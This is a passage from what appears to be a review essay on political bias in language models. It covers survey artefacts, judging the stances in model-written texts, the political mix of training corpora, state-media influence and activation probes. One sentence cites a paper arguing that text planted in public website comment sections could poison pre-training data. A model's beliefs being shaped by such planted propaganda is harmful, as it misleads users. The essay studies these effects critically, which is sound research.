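Mongolia shows how the alignment score can mislead. In 2025, Liu and colleagues were surprised by how well models matched Mongolian opinion, and suggested that the models might have learned about the country indirectly, from regional media or text in other languages. The newer study points to a simpler cause, which is that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so even a flat guess scores 0.863. When the prompt named no country, OLMo's stated percentages scored 0.888 against Mongolia, the second-highest score of the 66, although the model had seen almost no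 Mongolian text. That is only 0.025 better than a flat guess, while OLMo's score of 0.892 against the United States is 0.092 better.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions, with the weight chosen to keep the model's most likely answer on top without losing too much of the stated spread. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, this raised agreement with the most likely answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, which is unsurprising because the fitting procedure rewards such agreement. The average distance from human opinion, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to a different option, grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. OLMo's rank for Mongolia fell from second to tenth.

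A separate test of cultural knowledge provides better evidence for the weighted average. In 10 of 12 comparisons, a country's score under the weighted average tracked the model's knowledge of that country more closely than its score under the stated percentages did, but the test covered only 11 countries.

Liu and colleagues call the option probabilities a model's "behaviour" and the stated percentages its "knowledge". "Behaviour" fits only if people use the model to answer multiple-choice questions, which few do. "Knowledge" is too strong a word for the stated percentages, because they can score well just by being spread evenly across the options.

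### Wording, option order and language

Researchers who survey models also assume that the way they ask a question doesn't much affect the answer. Early studies often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. In 2024, *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (Röttger and others) questioned this practice. It found that models' positions could differ strongly when the models could answer in their own words, according to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025). In a summary of this research, *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that even asking whether a model "disagrees or agrees" instead of "agrees or disagrees" can change the result.

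Labat and colleagues tested such effects with questions from the European Values Study, each with five options. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, combining all 120 orders of the options, eight languages, letter or number labels, and three ways of ending the prompt. For each version, they recorded the option the model rated most likely. On ten trial questions, only seven of more than thirty models gave their most common answer in over 40% of versions on average, compared with 20% for random choice. All seven were post-trained. The most consistent, Llama-3.1-70B, reached 59% on a longer list of questions, or 77% if "strongly agree" counts as the same answer as "agree".

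Some of this variation may be meaningful, because models may have learned different views from text in different languages. Among the seven steadiest models, language and option order both affected the answers considerably, while labels and prompt endings hardly mattered. The subject also made a large difference. All seven models, in all eight languages, rejected preferring men over women for jobs. But Llama-3.1-70B's answers on whether work should come before leisure were split almost evenly between agreement, neutrality and disagreement. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that prompting could change some positions, but no technique they tried changed models' stances on the blockade of Qatar.

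Averaging over many versions of a question reduces the influence of any one wording, but it can make a model that ignores the question look moderate. A model that always picks the first of five options would choose each answer in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so its average would be spread evenly across the options, like the answers of a divided public. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, describe the same problem with the Political Compass. They tested eight models using 300 combinations of wording, answer format, language (14 in total) and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but how the questions were asked significantly affected each model's position. Random guessing and always choosing the first option both average out to the exact centre, so a small model that scores near the centre may just be responding weakly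 to the questions.

### Why base models are hard to survey

The last section argued that probabilities follow the training text. That applies most directly to base models, but surveys work worst on them because they often don't answer the question. Haller and colleagues asked the base versions of Llama and OLMo a yes-or-no question and found that "yes" and "no" usually weren't among the ten most likely next tokens. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) left base models out of its survey because they didn't follow the answer format. Lerner and Yvon cite Labat and colleagues as finding that base models' answers changed too much with the phrasing for a survey to assess them. Lerner and Yvon avoid questions by measuring perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text, on the words of political parties.

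Even if a base model gives some probability to each letter, those probabilities may have little to do with politics. When a prompt lists options and ends with "Answer:", the model predicts what would come next in a quiz or an exam, so its probability for A may partly reflect how often A is the answer in such documents.

Haller and colleagues gave models a document in which a political answer is the natural continuation. They used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in as candidates. For each politician, they showed the model 60 questions with that person's yes-or-no answers, followed by a new statement, such as that the innocent needn't worry about state security measures. They calculated a bias score by averaging the model's probability of "yes" over all the politicians and subtracting the share who had actually agreed. If the model's average was 60% and 70%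 of the politicians had agreed, the score would be −10 points.

They repeated this for seven statements, each reworded 50 times, and measured how much the bias score varied between wordings. These are the standard deviations for Llama 3.1, in percentage points:

| Model | Statement alone | With 60 real answers | With 60 random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | no usable answers | 4.6 | 5.2 |
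| 70B, base | no usable answers | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 8B, post-trained | 23.3 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 70B, post-trained | 25.7 | 14.5 | 17.4 |
| 405B, post-trained | 30.1 | 11.5 | 19.9 |

The examples made the post-trained models' answers steadier and made it possible to survey the base models. But examples with random answers worked almost as well as examples with real ones, except in the largest models, so the examples probably help mainly by showing what kind of answer should come next.

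Steady answers aren't necessarily informative, either. With the examples, the base version of OLMo predicted "no" for every politician and every statement. The 70B base model gave "yes" a probability of about 55% on average, with a standard deviation of only 9 points across all politicians and statements, compared with 41 points after post-training. Its average bias was 9.2 points, but this was largely because most of the statements had divided the politicians fairly evenly, so a model that always guessed near 50% could hardly be far off. On the two statements that hadn't, about stay-at-home parents and digitalisation, the base model was off by 21 and 24 points.

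Post-training raised the 70B model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers from 55% to 84%. Always choosing the more popular answer would have been right 62% of the time. The average size of the model's bias hardly changed, at 9.4 points, but its direction changed on some questions. For the statement that it is best for a child if one parent stays at home, the base model overestimated agreement by 21 points and the post-trained model underestimated it by 27. In the 8B model, the average bias more than doubled, from 12.8 to 28.7 points. Post-training can therefore change political predictions, but these results don't show a general shift to the left or right. The models were also filling in somebody else's questionnaire, and they may lean differently when the prompt contains no answers to follow.

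### Judging what models write

Many people ask chatbots to write something, but few ask them to fill in a survey, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests models with writing requests. It draws 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about [issue]", from 1.77 million opening messages in real chatbot conversations. It words each issue neutrally, positively and negatively ("capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Combining each wording with each template gives 2.49 million prompts.

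The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and sampled five responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. This produced over three million texts per model, too many for people to read, so they had Llama-3.1-70B, one of the eight models under test, label each text as only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal. On 500 responses that people had labelled, it scored 0.77 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, and 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same. It almost never labelled a text in favour as against.

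Röttger and colleagues counted a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral wording had the same label. Every model had a default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and 111 of those stances were for or against rather than neutral. Few people would object to some of these stances, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. On the ethics of abortion, the model nearly always wrote neutral texts, but it consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans. The models' stances were very similar to one another. They differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen was less critical than the rest.

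On 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters, using a website where volunteers vote yes or no on political questions. For both voters and texts, they subtracted the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models leaned against it, at around −0.5. The two scales aren't quite equivalent, because a text can be neutral but a voter on the site has to choose a side.

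GPT-4o-mini usually took the side the prompt asked for, though it often added a point for the other side. Its texts were mostly favourable on 167 issues when the prompt used the positive wording, and mostly unfavourable on 197 when it used the negative wording. A model's default stance is therefore weak evidence about which positions it can express.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, extended the method to Chinese. They chose 60 issues from American and Chinese news coverage and combined them with 100 IssueBench templates, in English and Chinese, to make 36,000 prompts. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was about equally accurate in both languages, with an F1 of roughly 0.8. On issues concerning China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's texts were entirely favourable in English and 30.2% in Chinese. For the American model Llama-3.3, the figures were 7.0% and 16.7%. Across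 all the issues, the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin.

These percentages are shares of the collected responses, not the model's probabilities. Lim and Röttger collected one response to each prompt at a temperature of 0, so all the variation comes from differences between the requests. DeepSeek's 30.2% is the share of Chinese prompts that led to an entirely favourable text, and the model's probability of writing such a text could be much higher or lower for any one prompt. IssueBench drew five responses to each prompt, so its figures reflect both differences between requests and random variation between responses to the same prompt.

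Judging free text comes closest to measuring what users see, but its results depend on how the issues are named. "Helping the homeless" was among the issues that GPT-4o-mini treated most favourably, and most people asked to write a blog post with that title would probably be favourable too. IssueBench compares models' texts with voters' opinions, not with texts that people wrote in response to the same requests, so it can't show how much of a default stance comes from the model and how much from the way people usually write about the subject.

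## The political mix of training data and how closely models follow it

If a model's probabilities follow its training text, a model with a political lean should come from text that leans the same way. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check this for the best-known chatbots. But a few organisations publish theirs, and researchers have started to compare counts of the political documents in these collections with the models' answers. The text leans left by these counts, and the answers also lean left. It is harder to establish how much the lean in the text explains the lean in the answers.

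### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen to share as little training data as possible. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had a random sample of between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pre-training set. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Neutral documents include those unrelated to politics and those that discuss it without clearly taking a side.

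| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
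| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pre-training sets took a political side, so the ratios describe a small part of what the models learned from. The post-training sets had even less political text, but it leaned much further left.

The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from an OLMo training set, it found 89% of the right-leaning documents and 81% of the left-leaning ones. Taken alone, these errors would mean the true ratios are higher than the table shows.

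Mistakes about neutral text could matter more. The classifier gave a left or right label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since only about 5% of all documents got such a label. The OLMo test contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to estimate how much lower. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, those errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. The instructions also defined the two sides in American terms, and some of their examples are debatable. They listed "death tax" as a right-leaning phrase and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, although "estate tax" is the tax's legal name.

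Ceron and colleagues also estimated the political mix from the documents' sources. They searched three pre-training sets for pages from the 94 most-visited American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the matching documents came from outlets whose articles leaned left more often than right. By that standard, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the imbalance in the web crawls may mostly reflect the one among popular news sites.

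The *f* of frequency matching applies to a single context, so none of these ratios measures it. Left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared many subjects, such as climate change and relations with China, but the right-leaning ones covered taxation, gun laws and Christianity more, while the left-leaning ones gave more space to minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. A corpus with twice as many left-leaning documents overall could still contain mostly right-leaning text about guns.

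### Comparing the text with the answers

For a closer comparison, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, including environmental protection, migration and welfare. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed a given policy. If *S* documents support it and *O* oppose it, the corpus has the stance

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

In RefinedWeb, for instance, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, which gives a stance of −0.09.

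To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. They then averaged the answers on each issue, again on a scale from −1 to 1.

The average correlation between a model's eight scores and those of its training data was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. For Pythia it was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so the Pythia results are compatible with no relationship. Pythia, a base model, gave many invalid answers, and Ceron and colleagues attribute its result to them.

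These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only eight points, so anything below about 0.71 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Five of the seven correlations behind the average come from versions of a single model, OLMo 3.

A bigger problem is that the corpora are so alike, with a correlation of 0.997 between the eight stances in RefinedWeb and those in The Pile. Falcon 2's answers correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, so mathematically they must correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with The Pile, a corpus its developers didn't use. A high correlation therefore shows that the models' answers and English-language web text lean in similar directions, which could have several causes, but it can't show that a model got its stances from its own training data.

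Correlation also ignores scale. About 79% of the RefinedWeb documents that took a side on environmental protection were in favour of it. If only 60% of a model's answers that took a side were in favour, the model could still correlate perfectly with the corpus, as long as its other stances were proportionally weaker too. The same is true if all its stances were proportionally stronger. Matching directions are therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities equal the shares in its data.

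The labels also add some uncertainty. When GPT-5.4 mini said that a document took a particular side, it was right 78% of the time on average. Even the two people who labelled the test documents agreed only moderately on some issues, such as cutting public spending. If GPT-5.4 mini tends to read ambiguous text as supporting the side that the tested models favour in their answers, the correlations will be too high.

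The results on policing and criminal justice do fit the idea that models' answers follow their training text. Most of the corpora had their weakest stance on this issue, and most of the models had a weak stance on it too. Ceron and colleagues say that the link between the data and the models' stances is an association and doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

Another possibility is that models resemble the public, which writes much of the web. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested this by comparing models with both survey respondents and training data. In the survey they used, at least 1,500 Americans per case said whether they agreed with the rulings in 32 US Supreme Court cases. When the Court sided with churches against pandemic limits on in-person services, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats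 agreed.

The researchers asked eight post-trained models the same questions, 30 times each. They then searched five public corpora for documents about each case, using keywords such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly each document supported the Court's decision.

Two versions of an earlier OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57, significantly higher than their correlations with the surveyed people. GPT-4o also correlated significantly more with three of the public corpora than with the surveyed people, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's training data. But Llama 3 70B correlated with a corpus similar to its training data at 0.53 and with Democrats at 0.48, a difference too small to mean much. T0 correlated only with the public as a whole, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any of the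 corpora related to its training data.

This is a better test because it has 32 points instead of eight, and it makes it less likely that OLMo simply mirrors American public opinion. But Xu and colleagues had the exact training corpus only for OLMo, and most of the other models correlated with the same three corpora regardless of which corpus was closest to their own data. Even a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation between cases.

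Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement between documents. If half the documents about a case strongly support the ruling and half strongly oppose it, their average rating is 3, the same as if every document were indifferent. The study can therefore show which way a corpus leans on a case, but not whether a model reproduces the disagreement.

### What happens when researchers change the text

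Only an experiment can show that training text causes a political lean. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early one in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, using two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They made six collections of text, one for each combination of leaning (left, center or right) and source (news sites or Reddit), and trained a copy of each model further on each collection. They then measured the copies' political leanings with the Political Compass test. RoBERTa predicts missing words instead of next words, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

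Left-leaning text generally moved the models towards the left and liberal side of the test, and right-leaning text moved them the other way. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale from −10 to 10. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news changed it by 0.64. Adding more partisan text and training for longer didn't push the scores to the extremes. This may be because the test prompts look little like news articles or Reddit threads, so a model can get much better at predicting partisan text without changing its test answers much.

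The shifts also slightly affected performance on practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained the altered versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The left-leaning versions scored one or two points higher than the right-leaning ones at detecting hate speech against Black people, and the right-leaning versions scored slightly higher at detecting hate speech against white people.

A newer experiment has better controls. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained copies of Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted articles, a second on other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same post-training in English.

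The researchers compared each copy's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model. If the extra text made no difference, the copy's answer should be more favourable to the government about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the prompts were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised the figure, but by less. Some of the shift must therefore come from training on Chinese text in general, and only the rest can be due to the scripting. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the copy trained on web pages answered yes, and the copy trained on scripted articles answered that it was a democracy.

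These comparisons count how often an answer is more favourable, but not by how much. The experiment also trained the model on a concentrated set of one kind of text at the end of its training, when it had seen little Chinese. In ordinary pre-training, the same articles would be mixed with a vast amount of other text. The result shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of commercial chatbots.

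### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues also measured how much text of this kind is in real training data. They compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set, with scripted articles and with news from an app that the Communist Party's Publicity Department reportedly helped develop. About 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with one of these sources. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

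If models match the frequencies in their training data, the higher figures are the relevant ones, because a prompt about a Chinese leader makes the model draw on text about that leader. State wording can be common in that text even when it is rare in the corpus as a whole. Filtering out official websites would remove little of this wording, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, and other websites had copied the rest.

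Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of commercial models, so the researchers tested for memorised text. They gave five models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from Chinese web pages. This suggests that their training data contained the articles or copies of them.

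The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. On questions about China, raters who didn't know which answer was which found the Chinese one more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On other questions, the split was about even. A wider comparison covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more likely models were to favour its government when answering in that language rather than in English. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the study, later repeated the audits with newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

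These comparisons between languages are weaker evidence than the training experiment because the pattern could have other causes. People who live under censorship may avoid criticising their government even in text that officials did not write or edit, and citizens of any country may write about it more warmly than foreigners do. But the experiment shows that scripted articles can produce the same pattern, so they plausibly contribute to the differences between languages.

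In English, state media are a much smaller part of the data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, another public training set, for pages from state and public media, which range from Russia's RT to the BBC. These pages made up 0.19% of the English text collected in 2025, but government-controlled outlets' share of that text rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The figures depend on how one classifies outlets such as Voice of America. With labels from 2022, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

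Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters began blocking web crawlers, while government-controlled outlets mostly didn't. The political mix of a corpus can therefore change even if outlets keep publishing the same material.

Languages with little text online are more exposed to influence from state and public media. These media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from government-controlled outlets. The share was 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk, all of it from independent media. People who don't run a news outlet may also be able to influence the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that text planted in public discussion sections of websites could plausibly end up in pre-training data.

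### Which parties' words models predict best

Surveys and audits examine what a model answers, but the perplexity scores that Lerner and Yvon calculated for party texts come directly from its probabilities. If a text *t* has *L* tokens, its perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

A perplexity of 18 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. Since different models split text into different tokens, Lerner and Yvon also used bits per character, which is −log₂ *P*(*t*) divided by the number of characters. Lower is better on both measures.

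Lerner and Yvon tested the base and post-trained versions of five models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The texts were party manifestos, speeches in national parliaments and proceedings of the European Parliament, in 37 languages. Long texts need fewer bits per character because their earlier words help to predict the later ones. For the manifestos and national speeches, they therefore chose samples in which every party had a similar mix of text lengths. In most languages, the differences between parties were still too large to be due to chance.

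To combine results from countries with different parties, the study grouped the parties into five families and ranked the families in each of ten languages. It scored the rankings with a Borda count, giving the worst-predicted family 0 points and the best-predicted 4. If no family had an advantage, each would average 2.0.

| Party family | Average score, lowest to highest of the ten models |
|---|---|
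| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Each model predicted nationalist parties' manifestos least well in almost every language. But all ten models predicted conservative manifestos better than those of parties to the left of the social democrats, so the ranking doesn't run from left to right. A simple excess of left-leaning text wouldn't produce that result, although Ceron and colleagues counted only English documents and these manifestos are in ten languages.

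Ranks don't show how large the gaps are. Under the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, sentences in Portuguese manifestos averaged 117 bits for the Socialist Party, 125 for the radical-left Left Bloc and 141 for the far-right Chega. In speeches to the Portuguese parliament, the average was 521 bits for the Socialists and 592 for Chega, but it was slightly higher, at 598, for Livre, a small green party of the left.

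The European Parliament results are similarly mixed. The same model's perplexity was 17.7 for the centre-left and 17.8 for the centre-right, the two largest groups, and 17.9 for a Eurosceptic group on the right. It was 21.7 for members who belonged to no group, many of them from the far right, and nearly as high for the Greens (21.0) and the liberals (20.6). Post-training raised most of these figures but hardly changed the order of the groups.

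Groups whose words had a high perplexity also tended to get worse translations. Lerner and Yvon had earlier scored the post-trained models' translations of the same European Parliament speeches, using automatic measures that compare a translation with a human one. The correlation between the perplexity of a translated sentence and translation quality was between −0.52 and −0.95, depending on the model and the measure, when the prompt included the original sentence. Without the original, it was between −0.26 and −0.88.

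With only eight groups, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.74 to be significant, and only the Qwen models reached that level without the original sentence. Some correlation is also expected, because a model seldom writes wording it considers improbable, and the automatic measures penalise translations whose wording differs from the human version.

### Whether equal perplexity would be fair

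Lerner and Yvon define a politically fair model as one that has the same perplexity for every party's texts. The test is practical because it works on base models and in any language with enough party documents. But it has a serious flaw as a definition of fairness, because some texts are harder to predict than others even for a perfect predictor.

As with the training loss, part of the average number of bits a model needs comes from the unpredictability of the texts, and only the excess is due to the model's shortcomings. A model will have a lower perplexity on the texts of a party that repeats the same slogans than on those of a party that uses unusual words, jokes or long lists of names. To make the two perplexities equal, a developer would have to make the model worse at predicting the first party's texts.

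Rarity matters too, though less directly than one might expect. Suppose that a party wrote a share *s* of all political text, and that *P*ₖ(*t*) is the probability a perfect predictor would give to a text *t* if it knew which party had written it. A perfect predictor that isn't told the party must still give *t* a probability of at least *s* × *P*ₖ(*t*), and so

$$-\log_2 P(t) \le -\log_2 P_k(t) + \log_2 \frac{1}{s}$$

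For a party that wrote 5% of the text, the last term is 4.3 bits. Even for a party that wrote a thousandth of it, the term is only 10 bits, spread over the whole text, because a few words are often enough to identify the speaker. The gap between Chega and the Socialists was 24 bits per sentence, so a model that matched frequencies perfectly would not produce it just because Chega's texts are rarer.

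The rest of the gap could come from style and subject matter, or from a model having had too few examples to learn how the party's supporters write. The second would be a reason for complaint. Perplexity alone can't distinguish the two, and Lerner and Yvon couldn't check how much text from each party was in the training data because the developers haven't released it. They also note that some of the party texts may have been in that data, which would lower the perplexity of those texts.

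Pairs of sentences that differ only in stance, such as "We will raise the minimum wage" and "We will freeze the minimum wage", would remove most of the differences in style. But they would test something narrower, because a party's vocabulary and choice of subjects are part of its politics.

A model could predict conservative speeches very well and still give progressive answers when asked for advice, so low perplexity on a party's speeches doesn't mean that the model's answers agree with that party. For a member of parliament who relies on machine translation, translation quality is a more direct test of fairness than the perplexity of the speech. Worse translations would put that member at a disadvantage even if this were due entirely to an unusual style.

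## How the prompt selects a viewpoint, and where the model stores it

A language model predicts what follows a particular prompt, and most prompts contain clues about who is writing. An essay on the minimum wage that opens with "working families" will probably argue something different from one that opens with "job creators", so a model that predicts text well should assign different probabilities to what comes after each phrase. The overall political mix of the training text matters most when the prompt reveals little about the author.

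Several researchers have looked for the numbers inside a network that reflect an author's politics, and have changed the slant of a model's writing by altering them. Political clues in ordinary conversations seem to affect the slant much less.

### A weighted average over camps

Suppose that everyone who writes about the minimum wage belongs to some camp. The probability that a favourable claim, A, comes next is then an average of how often each camp makes such a claim, weighted by how likely the author is to belong to that camp:

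$$P(A \mid \text{context}) = \sum_k P(A \mid \text{camp } k, \text{context}) \, P(\text{camp } k \mid \text{context})$$

Imagine only two camps. Supporters of a higher minimum wage write 62% of the text and make claim A 90% of the time. Opponents write the other 38% and make it 15% of the time. If the prompt gives no hint of the author's camp, the probability of A is

$$0.62 \times 0.90 + 0.38 \times 0.15 = 0.615$$

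or about 0.62. (It is a coincidence that this is also the supporters' share of the text.)

If the prompt also includes a phrase that is eight times as likely to come from an opponent as from a supporter, then by Bayes' rule the odds that the author is an opponent rise eightfold, from 38:62 to 304:62. The supporters' weight falls to 17% and the probability of A falls to 0.28.

| Cue in the prompt | Probability that the author is a supporter | Probability of A |
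|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0.62 |
| Eight times likelier from a supporter | 93% | 0.85 |
| Eight times likelier from an opponent | 17% | 0.28 |
| Two independent cues, each eight times likelier from an opponent | 2% | 0.17 |

However strong the cue, the probability of A stays between the two camps' rates, 0.15 and 0.90. A cue can therefore shift the probability less when the camps' rates are closer together. If supporters made the claim 65% of the time and opponents 60%, even certainty about the author's camp would move the probability by less than five points.

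The text the model has already written is also part of the context. Suppose each camp makes another claim, B, as often as it makes A. The probability of B is 0.62 before the model writes anything, 0.83 after it writes A, and 0.27 after it writes the opposite of A. The probability shifts because the initial 0.62 describes a mixture of committed authors rather than one moderate author, so sampled essays will tend to stay on one side.

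*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) builds a statistical theory on a general form of this idea, in which every document has a randomly drawn hidden context that its words depend on. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to assistants. They propose that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a political cue in a chat competes with a strong prior that the next words will come from an assistant rather than a partisan.

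The mixture account describes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model contains a list of camps and updates their weights. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for the training text however one sorts the authors into camps, and any model that matched the frequencies in that text would fit the formula. A model could reach the same probabilities by learning which phrases tend to occur together, without representing camps at all.

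Real models also depart from the account in that a cue can move their predictions in the wrong direction. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 open models a person's gender, age, race and education, and compared the models' predictions with the judgements of real people from that group, for instance about how offensive a text was. The descriptions moved predictions closer to the judgements of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. A comparison of base and post-trained models pointed to instruction tuning as a possible cause. The tasks weren't about politics.

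### Reading an author's politics inside a model

To see whether a model represents an author's politics, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights so that the total predicts something they can check, such as how a politician votes.

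Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and began the answer with "In 2019", the politician's name and "said that". They then fitted a probe to each attention head (Llama 2 has 1,024) to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which uses voting records to place politicians between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative).

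For politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best single head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised this to between 0.864 and 0.885. The most predictive heads were mostly in the middle layers. More flexible formulas did about as well as linear ones. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15.

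These results are weaker evidence of a graded political scale than they seem, because party accounts for so much of a politician's position. If the two parties were equal in size and didn't overlap on the scale, a probe that gave every Democrat one score and every Republican another would have a rank correlation of 0.87. The probes may therefore have detected little more than party, which a model could have memorised along with each politician's name.

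A test on news outlets is more convincing. Kim and colleagues prompted the models to report something from each of 400 American outlets and applied the same probes without refitting them. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels score articles on a left-right scale. Outlets have no voting record, so the probes must have picked up something that politicians and outlets share. That could still be reputation, since people often comment online on which way outlets lean.

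*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, with the names removed. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then fitted a probe to the activations after each of the model's 32 layers. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers, and their performance levelled off from about layer 14. The probe at layer 18 had an AUC of 0.945, which means it rated a randomly chosen Republican tweet as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

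The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the AUC measures ranking and the 64.4% measures correct labels. If a third of the tweets contained no clue to the author's party and the probe sorted the others perfectly, its AUC would be 0.944, but it would label only 83% of tweets correctly because it would have to guess on that third. Some of the gap is therefore due to the choice of measure, but 83% is still far above 64.4%.

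Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. That is plausible, but the probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets, while the model answered without any. A probe can learn that members of one party tweet more about certain subjects even if the model doesn't use that fact to identify party.

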